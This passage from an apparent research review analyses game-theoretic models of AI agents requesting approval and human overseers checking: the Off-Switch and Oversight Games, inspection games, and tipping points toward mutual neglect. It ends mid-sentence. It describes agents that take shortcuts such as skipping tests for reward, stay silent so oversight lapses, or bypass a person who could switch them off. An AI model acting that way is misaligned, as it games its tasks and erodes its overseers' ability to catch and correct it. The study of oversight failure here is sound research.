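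This argument is about incentives, and the robot experiments didn't test it. It also assumes that training runs long enough for the agent to learn how its behaviour affects what the developer does later. An agent rewarded separately for each short task would have less opportunity to learn this.

### Varying one side at a time

None of these experiments deliberately varied both the machine's behaviour and the person's. Parasuraman and colleagues varied when the machine handed back a task. Reagan and colleagues compared versions of Pilot Assist only because it was updated during their study, and each driver used only one version. In the robot experiments, the researchers chose the robot's strategy and observed how people responded.

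Anthropic's usage data on language-model assistants cover months in which both users and models changed. But nobody assigned people to a model version or to a way of checking, so the data can't show how much each change caused the other.

A stronger test would need at least four groups. Half the participants would work with an agent whose requests adapt to them, and half with one whose requests follow a fixed rule. Within each half, only some would have a strong reason to check, such as a fine for missed errors. If adaptive requests raised the catch rate among people with a reason to check but lowered it among the others, the same agent would be correcting one group's habits and reinforcing the other's. An experiment that varied only the agent could average these opposite effects and find no difference.

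## What happens when an asking agent and its overseer learn together?

Two learners are easier to study in a mathematical game than in a laboratory because the researcher can specify exactly what each gains and loses. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, an AI learns when to ask while its overseer learns when to check. The game builds on a simpler one about whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

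### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot is a coding agent that plans to delete some old branches. It estimates a 90% chance that this saves the developer 10 minutes and a 10% chance that it loses them 50. Deleting at once saves 4 minutes on average. Asking first saves 9 if the developer always judges correctly, because the developer blocks the bad deletions. The agent therefore does better by asking, even though it is fairly confident.

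Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the average good the action might do (9 minutes here) and the average harm (5 minutes). If the agent were certain the deletion was useful, the gain would be zero.

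The gain also shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the developer stops only 60% of bad deletions and never blocks a good one, asking gains 3 minutes instead of 5. If the developer approves everything, asking gains nothing. A robot that is certain it is right should bypass anyone who might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion, that when people have limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. But designers can't make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless.

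In the original game there is a single decision, asking is free, and the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the last of these assumptions. In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

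| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. So even an AI that shares a perfectly rational user's goals should sometimes not ask. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the user more information makes it optimal for the AI to ask less.

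### The moves and the shared reward

The Oversight Game extends the single decision to a sequence of decisions. At each step, a trained model with frozen weights proposes an action. The AI player then chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the overseer simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the overseer oversees, the overseer can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

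The overseer therefore can't stop an action the AI didn't ask about. Overman and Bayati ruled this out to model settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible. The overseer also has to choose before knowing whether the AI has asked, so "oversee" is more like deciding in advance to pay attention than reading a permission prompt.

The Off-Switch Game is a special case with one decision, an overseer who always oversees, and no correction except shutdown. But in the older game the AI asks because it is uncertain about the person's preferences, whereas here it learns from experience that asking in some situations leads to a higher reward.

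In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward at each step:

−(violation penalty) × [an unsafe action happens] − (asking cost) × [the AI asks] − (oversight cost) × [the overseer oversees]

As before, each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. In one of Overman and Bayati's tasks, a user asks an agent to give everyone invited to tonight's party access to a smart lock. The agent has to work out who was invited. Without oversight, this step goes wrong 80% of the time, with a penalty of 40, while asking and overseeing cost 3 each. Leaving aside what happens later in the task, the average reward for the step is:

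| | The overseer trusts | The overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| The AI asks | −35 | −6 |

Asking and overseeing are worthwhile only together, so neglect (the top left cell) can also be stable, because neither player gains by leaving it unless the other does too. At a step that carries no risk, that cell is worth 0, the highest value of the four.

### Two learners on one hill

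A Markov game is a game with many rounds in which the players' choices affect the situation they face next. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Players who learn at the same time may never reach one, because each player's improvement changes the problem for the others.

The agent and its overseer do reach an equilibrium if their interaction is a Markov potential game. In such a game, when one player changes strategy while the others keep theirs, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single shared quantity, called the potential. The players are like two people pushing a cart uphill in fog, one able to move it only north or south and the other only east or west. Each follows the slope in their own direction, and together they move the cart up the same hill.

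In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved this for independent policy gradient, in which each player repeatedly makes a small change to its own strategy in the direction that most raises its own expected reward. In a potential game, these changes add up to one step up the potential. The potential has a maximum, so the steps eventually become small, and the players are then close to an equilibrium.

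The number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² when players know the slope exactly and 1/ε⁶ when they estimate it from samples, where ε is the most any player could still gain by changing strategy alone. Halving ε can therefore take 4 times as many steps in the first case and 64 times as many in the second. The players may also settle on an equilibrium that isn't the best one, because the proof shows only that they approach some equilibrium.

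Any game in which all players receive the same reward is a Markov potential game. When their rewards differ, it can be hard to tell whether a game is one. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which the players have no conflict within either of two situations, but each prefers a different situation, and that is enough to keep the game from being a Markov potential game.

A developer and an agent learn as they work, from one outcome at a time. In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) proved a result for players in roughly this position. The players never start over, each sees only their own cost in each round, and a single shared function, called a potential, approximately tracks their incentives. After T rounds, their average distance from equilibrium is at most about T^(−2/15), plus some errors that never disappear. Halving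 the shrinking part of this bound takes about 180 times as many rounds, although real learners could be much faster because it is only an upper bound. The result also requires players to see their cost in each round, which a developer who approves actions without reading them often can't do.

### What the theorems guarantee

In their first theorem, Overman and Bayati prove that if an AI starts acting alone in a situation where it used to ask, and the change doesn't lower its own expected reward, then it doesn't lower the person's either. This holds when the game is a Markov potential game and satisfies what they call the ask-burden assumption.

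In a potential game, each player's expected reward splits into the potential and a private term that depends only on the other player's strategy:

AI's reward = potential + a term set by the person's strategy

Person's reward = potential + a term set by the AI's strategy

When the AI asks less and the person's strategy stays the same, the AI's private term also stays the same. So if the AI's reward rises by 3, the potential has risen by 3. The person's reward changes by the same 3 plus any change in their own private term. Under the ask-burden assumption, that term doesn't fall when the AI asks less, so the person gains at least 3.

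The assumption excludes people who benefit from being asked in ways the potential does not include. A doctor who maintains her skills by handling deferred cases could be one of them, because an AI that ignored this benefit might gain by asking less while the doctor lost.

The proof also holds the person's strategy fixed, even when Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a long series of changes in which the AI asks less and less. The theorem therefore doesn't cover what happens if a developer reads requests less carefully as they become rarer.

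With a shared reward, both conditions hold automatically, because whatever raises one player's reward raises the other's. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with separate rewards, in which the overseer can correct the AI only by shutting it down. For the ask-burden assumption to hold there, they require the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the person as to the AI. An overeager agent could easily violate this requirement, for example if its training rewarded it for finishing a task that its user would rather have stopped.

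A second theorem covers safety under the shared reward. It assumes that at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action. In the safe pair with the lowest expected total penalty for asking and overseeing, neither player can lower that penalty alone without giving up safety. Both players count the same total, so if either could lower it safely, another safe pair would have a lower penalty.

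This theorem compares safe strategies only with each other. To keep the players from choosing unsafe ones, the violation penalty has to be large enough. Overman and Bayati prove that the best pair of strategies is safe if

penalty > (asking cost + oversight cost) / [(1 − γ) × η].

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe pair of strategies. With the numbers from the first experiment (costs of 0.1 each, γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 50), the guarantee holds only if η is above 40%, so it would not cover a pair of strategies that led to a violation one time in ten. The proof also gives every violation full weight, but the reward discounts later ones, so a violation late in a task needs a larger penalty than the formula gives. The result concerns the highest point of the potential,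 and independent learners may stop at a lower one.

Other results hold when the AI's and the person's interests differ slightly. If their expected rewards never differ by more than δ, and the AI gains more than 2δ by acting alone, the person gains as well. If each one's reward per step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, a change that benefits the AI can reduce the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This second bound is loose, since with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it is 200, equal to four violations at a penalty of 50 each.

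Safety may also make the system worse at its task. If each correction reduces future task reward by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

### Lava and party guests

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-12 grid to reach a goal. Overman and Bayati trained it on a map of dirt paths and grass, froze its policy, and then placed lava at three points on its usual route. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random moves that avoided the lava.

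At first both players intervened at about 50% of steps, and the violation rate was about 15%. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the intervention rate settled at 28%. The robot still reached its goal. Random corrections were enough because the frozen model could reach the goal from wherever a correction left it.

In a variant, the AI alone was penalized for asking and the overseer alone for overseeing, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times as large. The pair still avoided all violations. The AI asked at about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw at about 32%, so at least 8% of the time the AI asked and the overseer did not check.

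The second experiment used language models. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which vague instructions could lead an AI assistant to do harm, and used a separate model to turn each one into a small map of steps and outcomes. A typical map had around ten steps, two of them risky. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one playing the AI and the other the overseer, learned separately on 114 of the scenarios. At each step, each copy read a short description and answered with one word.

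The rewards were meant to punish both never asking and always asking. In the smart-lock task, never asking loses an average of 32 points and always asking loses 18. Asking and overseeing only at the two risky steps earns about 11 to 13 points under the stated rewards. Overman and Bayati give 21, which seems to leave out some of the deductions. On the 30 scenarios not used for training, the pair's average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4.

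| | Risky steps, before training | Risky steps, after | Safe steps, before training | Safe steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI asks | about 85% | 99.4% | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| The overseer oversees | about 85% | 99.8% | 40–50% | 2.7% |

These are averages over ten training runs. In one run the AI still asked at 19% of safe steps.

The models were good at recognising risk before training, partly because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or the task was unclear. They mostly learned not to ask or oversee when a step was safe. They also started as copies of the same model with similar instructions, so they probably agreed from the beginning about what looked risky, while a developer and an agent may not.

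If a coding agent took 200 actions a day, two of them harmful, and asked at these rates, it would make about ten requests, which would nearly always cover both harmful actions. Its request precision would be about 20%, as with the excellent ranking in the earlier example.

But the "human" in this experiment was a language model that saw at most the last three steps of the current task, so a hundred harmless requests couldn't make it less attentive. Also, whenever the AI asked and the overseer oversaw at a risky step, the violation didn't happen. By contrast, Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires, a malicious action hidden among 50 routine ones got through 40% of the time when the system asked about most routine actions.

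The overseer also saw the penalty for every violation during training, which a person often doesn't see. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people still need to be done. Their experiment shows that two learners can find a good division of labour when the overseer's ability stays constant and both are penalized for every mistake.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The Oversight Game assumes both players understand the situation equally well. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private knowledge. The person knows how much they value each possible outcome, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is sound.

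In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. Fetching the item is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the plan looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points. The operator can accept the plan or stop it, but can't inspect the shelf.

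Suppose the operator treats a request as routine and learns nothing from it. The plan would still look worth 49 points to the operator, who would approve it. A request subtracts 100 points and would change nothing, so the robot's best choice is not to ask. The stack falls, even though the robot knew about the bracket and the operator would have stopped the plan if they had known about it too.

If both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, the operator can infer from a request that the plan is worth −840, and stops it. The robot doesn't know whether this operator minds accidents enough to stop the plan, and puts the chance at 50%. In a hazardous case, asking gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points. Asking would be worthwhile at any chance above about 12%.

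Tong proved that when the operator treats a robot's request as a warning, the operator's initial belief about the hazard makes no difference to whether the robot should ask. If the operator doesn't treat requests as warnings, asking helps only when the operator already thinks a hazard is more than 34% likely, and below that level avoidable accidents happen. Tong points out that the same thing can happen when a chief executive who can't read code supervises a coding agent.

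Real requests are rarely such clear signals. If an agent also asks about harmless actions, someone who can't inspect the action should set the probability of a hazard equal to the agent's request precision. In Tong's example, they should stop the plan only if the precision is above 34%. At the 20% worked out above for a coding agent, they would approve everything, including the harmful actions. A developer who can read the code has less of this problem, because they can reject the harmful actions and approve the rest.

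Tong uses a contextual bandit, a model in which one round's action doesn't change the physical situation in the next, but the players' beliefs carry over. Tong describes two ways an operator who ignores requests at first could come to heed them.

One way the operator can learn is from accidents. The robot goes ahead, the operator sees the results, and the operator's belief that its plans are hazardous rises until it passes the threshold of 34%. The expected number of rounds this takes is at least L/η and at most (L + M)/η, where L is the distance from the starting belief to the threshold in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), η is the average evidence from one outcome, and M is the most evidence a single outcome can provide.

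In the warehouse, one round is enough, because even the mildest result of a hazardous plan would raise the operator's belief above the 34% threshold. Subtler damage takes longer to notice. If a bad plan caused visible trouble in 10% of rounds and a good one in 5%, an operator whose belief started at 30% would need between 9 and 42 rounds on average to pass the same threshold. One who started at 1% would need between 190 and 224, and the damage would continue throughout.

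The other way is for the robot to ask even though the operator will approve this time. Tong assumes that the operator takes the request into account from the next round on. The first request loses 100 points and prevents nothing, but afterwards an operator who minds accidents stops the plan every time. This does better than never asking if the chance of having such an operator is above 12% divided by the discount factor, or about 13% if the factor is 0.9.

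In Tong's model, even a request that the operator ignores can help later, because the operator knows that the robot asks only about hazards. A developer who has approved a hundred harmless requests has learned that the agent often asks when nothing is wrong, so one more request would do little to change their mind.

The model also assumes that a hazard stays the same from round to round, so evidence from one round applies to the next. A coding agent's actions vary much more, and the developer may learn little about one kind of action from an accident with another. Tong leaves open how an AI should best combine the two ways of changing the operator's belief, and what happens when actions change the situation.

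## When would two learners settle on neglect?

Overman and Bayati's learners settled on oversight, but their smart-lock task showed that neglect can also be stable under the same reward. The outcome depends on the habits a pair starts with. Overman and Bayati do not calculate how, so the calculation below is a new analysis of their published reward.

### Two stable habits

Take one kind of risky step, and let L be the expected harm if the action goes ahead unexamined. The agent asks at a share x of these steps, and the person checks at a share y. As in the Oversight Game, a check prevents harm only if the agent has asked. Assume for now that the person catches every harmful action they check. Then:

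gain from asking = y × L − cost of asking

gain from checking = x × L − cost of checking

If the person never checks, y is 0 and asking only adds a cost. If the agent never asks, checking only adds a cost. Neglect is therefore stable whenever asking and checking both have a cost above zero. Oversight is also stable as long as L is larger than each cost.

Say L is 1 and both costs are 0.3. With full oversight the pair loses 0.6 per step, and with neglect it loses 1.

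A pair can also get stuck with too much oversight. If asking and checking each cost 0.6, together they would cost 1.2 to prevent a harm of 1. But if only one of the pair stopped, that one would save 0.6 and cause a harm of 1, so neither would stop.

### The tipping point

To see where two learners end up, we need a rule for how habits change. Replicator dynamics, a standard rule from evolutionary game theory, makes a habit grow in proportion to its payoff advantage:

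rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × gain from asking

rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × gain from checking

The factor x(1 − x) makes a habit slow to change when it is nearly absent or nearly universal.

With L = 1 and costs of 0.3, both gains are zero when the agent asks 30% of the time and the person checks 30% of the time. This is the tipping point. If both start above it, they move toward oversight, and if both start below it, they move toward neglect. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which habit changes faster:

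| Share of risky steps the agent asks about at first | Share the person must check at first to reach oversight |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 85% |
| 10% | more than 57% |
| 30% | more than 30% |
| 50% | more than 14% |
| 90% | more than 0.4% |

Avoiding neglect is much easier than escaping it. When the agent asks half the time, even a fairly careless person checks enough to avoid neglect. Once the agent has almost stopped asking, the person has to check nearly everything to escape it, and most of those checks achieve nothing because the agent didn't ask.

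The 14% figure is for an agent and a person who learn equally fast. If the agent learns four times as fast as the person, the figure rises to about 21%, because the agent stops asking before the person has learned that checking is worthwhile. If the person learns four times as fast, it falls to about 5%. Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours, so the case where the agent learns faster may be more realistic. Other learning rules would also change these percentages, but the tipping point stays the same under any rule that strengthens a habit when it is beneficial and weakens it when it isn't.

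Each learner's cost affects what the other has to do. The cost of asking determines how often the person has to check, because the agent keeps asking only if enough of its requests prevent harm. If a company raises the penalty for interrupting people, those people have to be more attentive, or the agent will learn to stay silent.

Neglect is also more likely when the person misses harmful actions. If they stop only 70% of the harmful actions they check, the tipping point rises from 0.30 to about 0.43. To avoid neglect, a person facing an agent that asks half the time must then start by checking 36% of the time instead of 14%. Oversight is no longer stable if the catch rate is below 30%. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 14% of the dangerous commands, so under these assumptions a pair with such a reviewer would always end in neglect.

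L also depends on how well the pair can tell risky actions from safe ones. In the running example of 2 harmful actions in 200, if nobody can tell them apart, checking breaks even only when the agent asks about all 200. If the agent can pick out ten actions that include both harmful ones, each of the ten has an expected harm of ten minutes and takes half a minute to read. Checking is then worthwhile once the agent asks about more than 5% of the ten.

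### Why the published experiments avoided neglect

The same formula gives the tipping points in Overman and Bayati's own tests, leaving aside what happens later in the task:

| Risky step | Expected harm | Cost of asking, and of checking | Tipping point | Where the learners started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot about to enter lava | 50 | 0.1 | 0.002 | about 50% |
| Agent giving party guests access to a smart lock | 32 | 3 | 0.09 | about 85% |

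The robot and its overseer would have settled on oversight from almost any starting point. In the language-model test, the tipping point is at most about a third, far below 85%, even at the mildest risk the design allowed. Both experiments are therefore weak evidence about a pair that starts with a developer who approves nearly every prompt and an agent that has learned to avoid interrupting.

A better test would use the same tasks with higher costs, or start both models at 10%. If the calculation is right, some of those pairs should settle on neglect even though they share a reward and observe every penalty.

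### When the person doesn't bear the harm

So far both players have wanted the same thing, but their interests differ if customers bear nine-tenths of the harm. Checking then spares the developer at most 0.1 of harm, even when the agent always asks, and the developer gives up 0.3 to check. The developer therefore stops checking, the agent's requests become pointless, and neglect is the only stable outcome.

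*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a text game to study this kind of problem. Each agent has a hidden unsafe option that only another agent can reveal, and the other agent has to pay to look. Looking can be worthwhile for the group even when it isn't for the agent that pays.

### The inspection game

An agent may also gain from something the person doesn't want. For example, it might earn reward for finishing a task, and earn it faster by skipping the tests. Game theorists call this an inspection game. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection. Unlike in the Oversight Game, the inspector can look whether or not the other player asks.

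*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a "solver" model that produces answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to examine them. The paper treats an agent as having an incentive for a behaviour whenever training makes that behaviour more likely, so the agent need not plan to deceive anyone.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from taking a shortcut and loses 5 if it is caught, while the overseer gains 10 points from a catch and loses 1 for each check. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the overseer doesn't check, the agent takes shortcuts, which makes checking worthwhile. Once the overseer starts checking, the agent stops taking shortcuts, so checks find nothing and the overseer stops again.

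There is a balance if both players randomise. When the overseer always judges correctly, Agarwal and colleagues' formulas reduce to:

share of actions checked = gain from a shortcut / loss if caught = 1/5 = 20%

share of actions with a shortcut = cost of a check / gain from a catch = 1/10 = 10%

Each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs, so if the penalty for getting caught doubles to 10, the agent takes as many shortcuts as before, while checks fall from 20% to 10%. The share of all actions that contain an uncaught shortcut therefore rises from 8% to 9%. Halving the effort a check takes works better, because it halves the rate of shortcuts to 5%.

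Learners may never reach this balance. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and focused on those whose equilibrium requires both players to use every option some of the time. They proved that under a broad family of learning rules, including replicator dynamics, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again, so the players keep circling the equilibrium without settling on it. This holds even if the two players follow different rules within the family.

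The inspection game isn't zero-sum as written, but it has the same incentives as a zero-sum game once each player's payoffs are rescaled, so the result still applies. An overseer and an agent could alternate between lax periods and crackdowns indefinitely, each responding sensibly to the other's recent behavior.

Under replicator dynamics, the averages over a full cycle equal the balanced rates, so the agent still takes shortcuts 10% of the time and 8% of actions contain an uncaught shortcut. But the harm comes in bursts, so an organisation that looked only during a strict phase would think it had solved the problem.

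This game is more reassuring than the game of shared interests in one respect, because neglect doesn't last. When the overseer stops checking, the agent behaves worse, which gives the overseer a reason to start again. That holds only if the overseer notices the harm and catching a shortcut is worth the effort of checking. If it isn't worth the effort, the stable outcome is an agent that takes shortcuts and an overseer who never checks.

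Mertikopoulos and colleagues also assume smooth, continuous learning and a game that stays the same. A developer's habits change abruptly and a company releases new models from time to time, so a regular cycle is unlikely. The more useful prediction is that a period of careful checking can cause a later period of neglect.

### Changing the rewards, or committing to inspect

One way out of the cycle is to keep changing the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had recently performed by the designers' own standard.

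With adaptive rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under the simpler of the fixed sets, but the solver also declined more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had a single training run, and the main results measure the solver's errors, not how often the auditor checked. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that adaptive rewards reduce wrong answers, but little about whether they keep an overseer vigilant.

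Another solution is for the overseer to commit to a checking rate in advance. In the example, if the overseer reliably checks 21% of actions, every shortcut leaves the agent worse off on average, and the agent learns to stop taking them. The commitment is hard to keep because, once the agent has stopped, every check finds nothing.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies such commitments for a client who pays an AI agent for results. For example, a client might promise to inspect a random 10% of the code modules that pass a first evaluation. The paper proves that this setting has no best contract, because the client can always do slightly better by offering a larger payment that the agent is less likely to receive. In the limit, the payment is infinite and the chance of receiving it is zero. Real budgets rule that out, and so would even slight risk aversion in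 the agent.

### Why a better agent can mean less effort

L shrinks as an agent improves. If an agent makes half as many errors, L falls from 1 to 0.5 and the tipping point doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Neglect becomes easier to fall into but also less of a mistake. Once L is below 0.6, the burden of oversight outweighs the harm it prevents.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied a similar problem among people. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information that determines the decision. In their model, a subordinate has less reason to investigate when the boss is likely to overrule them. A developer who approves whatever an agent proposes has formal authority but very little real authority.

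In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an organisation that can let either an AI or a person make a decision. The AI's choices may match the organisation's goals more closely, but the person has to be motivated to find out what each option is worth. An organisation that wants that effort is more likely to let the person decide. It also invests less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI.

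Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a prediction about accuracy. In a simplified version of the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to a person, effort subtracts 0.2, and effort always leads to the right answer. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the person investigates, because doing so removes a 25% chance of error. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, investigating would remove only a 15% chance of error, so the person follows its advice and makes worse decisions than with the less accurate AI, being wrong 15% of the time instead of never.

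### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired at their usual hourly rates through a freelancing platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so the right answers were known. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

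He randomly assigned recruiters to a nearly perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was. They judged the first 4 applications alone and the next 8 with the AI's help, and learned after each whether they had been right. Only the last 32, without feedback, counted. The averages below come from his regression estimates, after he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

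| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the better AI spent nearly as long as those with no AI. The gap may therefore come more from the worse AI making recruiters more attentive than from the better AI making them less so.

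The evidence about accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the confidence-weighted scale is borderline (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis accounts for). The extra effort is also less clear when measured in clicks on the application (p = 0.29).

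Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85% AI did about 11 points worse than the AI would have done alone. He concludes that for a simple prediction task like this one, removing the recruiters would be better than keeping them alert. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. The case for keeping a person alert is stronger when the person knows something the AI doesn't, as a developer often does about what they want.

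Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have been responding to those words. He expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

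The rate at which recruiters followed the AI is also puzzling. If they followed a 75% accurate AI 53% of the time and were right 75% of the time, they must have been right in about 95% of the cases the AI got wrong, but only 69% of those it got right. Perhaps the AI's errors were easy to spot. Counting who "followed" the AI may also be less straightforward than it sounds.

Much of the benefit of the 75% AI came from more experienced recruiters, who did worse than others with the nearly perfect AI because they overruled it more. None of the AIs learned, and each recruiter worked for about an hour. The experiment therefore tests only one part of the two-learner model, that people put in less effort when an error is less likely, but its evidence for that part is fairly persuasive.

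### People are not replicators

The tipping-point calculation assumes a person adjusts how often they check according to what they gain from it. But people often change *how* they check instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as signs that an answer was accurate. Someone who checks this way may examine as many requests as before but catch fewer errors. In the model, a lower catch rate raises the tipping point, so the pair could move toward neglect with no visible drop in checking.

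Some people hardly adjust. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, trust stayed flat while the assistant's reliability changed from perfect to useless. When a person doesn't adjust, the outcome depends entirely on the agent. With L = 1 and costs of 0.3, an agent paired with someone who checks a fixed 35% of requests will learn to ask every time, and one paired with someone who checks a fixed 25% will learn never to ask.

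Both learners also respond only to the harm they notice. If someone traces only half the damage to the agent, L looks like 0.5 and the tipping point is 0.6. If someone traces a tenth of it, neither asking nor checking ever seems worthwhile. This may be the model's most worrying implication, because neglect can set in without anyone being lazy or having conflicting interests.

In the model, people learn from average harm, but a single vivid accident, such as a deleted database, can change a developer's behaviour overnight. Suppose an accident raises checking from 5% to 70%. By the table above, that would rescue a pair from neglect if the agent still asks about 10% of risky steps, but not if it asks about 1%. The developer also has to stay alert until the agent changes. An agent that asks about 10% of risky steps gives the developer little to catch, so the new habit of checking starts to fade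 at once. If the next model version arrives in six months, the agent may never learn from the period when the developer was alert.

Institutions can change the game by using software that forces the agent to stop at every risky step. This fixes x at 1, so checking gains 0.7 per step. The person's habit of checking then grows from any starting point above zero, and neglect is no longer stable. But the rule has to apply only to risky steps, since a person who gets requests at every step has little reason to read them.

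An institution could fix the person's side instead. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more security alerts automatically when its operators are overloaded. Because this could train operators to approve without thinking, the system must still send some cases to a person regardless, and keep a record of everything it handled alone. The proposal is a concept, and its central claim, that conditions in the working environment predict how well people review, is still a hypothesis.

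Institutions can also make neglect more stable. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people who each have good reason to delegate can together lower the standard of checking for everyone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If every team on a project approves agents' work unread, a developer who reads carefully looks slow. Hila treats such states as only temporarily stable, since a run of visible errors or a new professional norm can move people into a different one. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on how large a disruption this would require.

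To tell these accounts apart, researchers could train half of a group of developers to check nearly everything and the other half to check very little, then give both halves identical agents that learn from the developers' responses. If there is a tipping point, the halves' checking rates should move further apart over the following weeks. If people settle on the amount of checking that the risk justifies, the rates should converge. If the inspection game is the better description, checking should rise and fall in both halves.

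## What has kept people checking, and how can decline be noticed?

In many deployments, the people whose checking might decline are also the main source of evidence about how well the agent works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. If those people stop reading carefully, their evaluations won't show it. A company therefore needs an independent measure of checking to notice a decline and to find out whether a remedy works.

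### Why the approval rate can't reveal neglect

The approval rate mixes several things together:

share of requests refused = (share harmful × catch rate) + (share harmless × share of harmless requests refused)

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are harmful and a developer refuses 3% of all requests. If the share of harmful requests the developer catches falls from 17% to 5%, the approval rate rises only from 97% to 97.12%. Even if nothing else changed, a company would need about 310,000 requests before the fall and as many after it to detect this rise reliably. If the developer also began refusing slightly more requests over coding style, the approval rate could go down even though the developer was catching fewer harmful requests.

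The approval rate can also rise because the agent has improved. If a careful developer catches 80% of harmful requests and the agent starts making half as many, the approval rate rises by 0.4 points, more than three times the rise from the collapse in checking.

### How many seeded tests are enough?

In a seeded test, the company knows that the planted request is bad, so it can measure the catch rate directly. The difficulty is getting enough tests. To compare catch rates p₁ and p₂ in two periods, with an average of p̄, a standard formula gives the number needed in each period:

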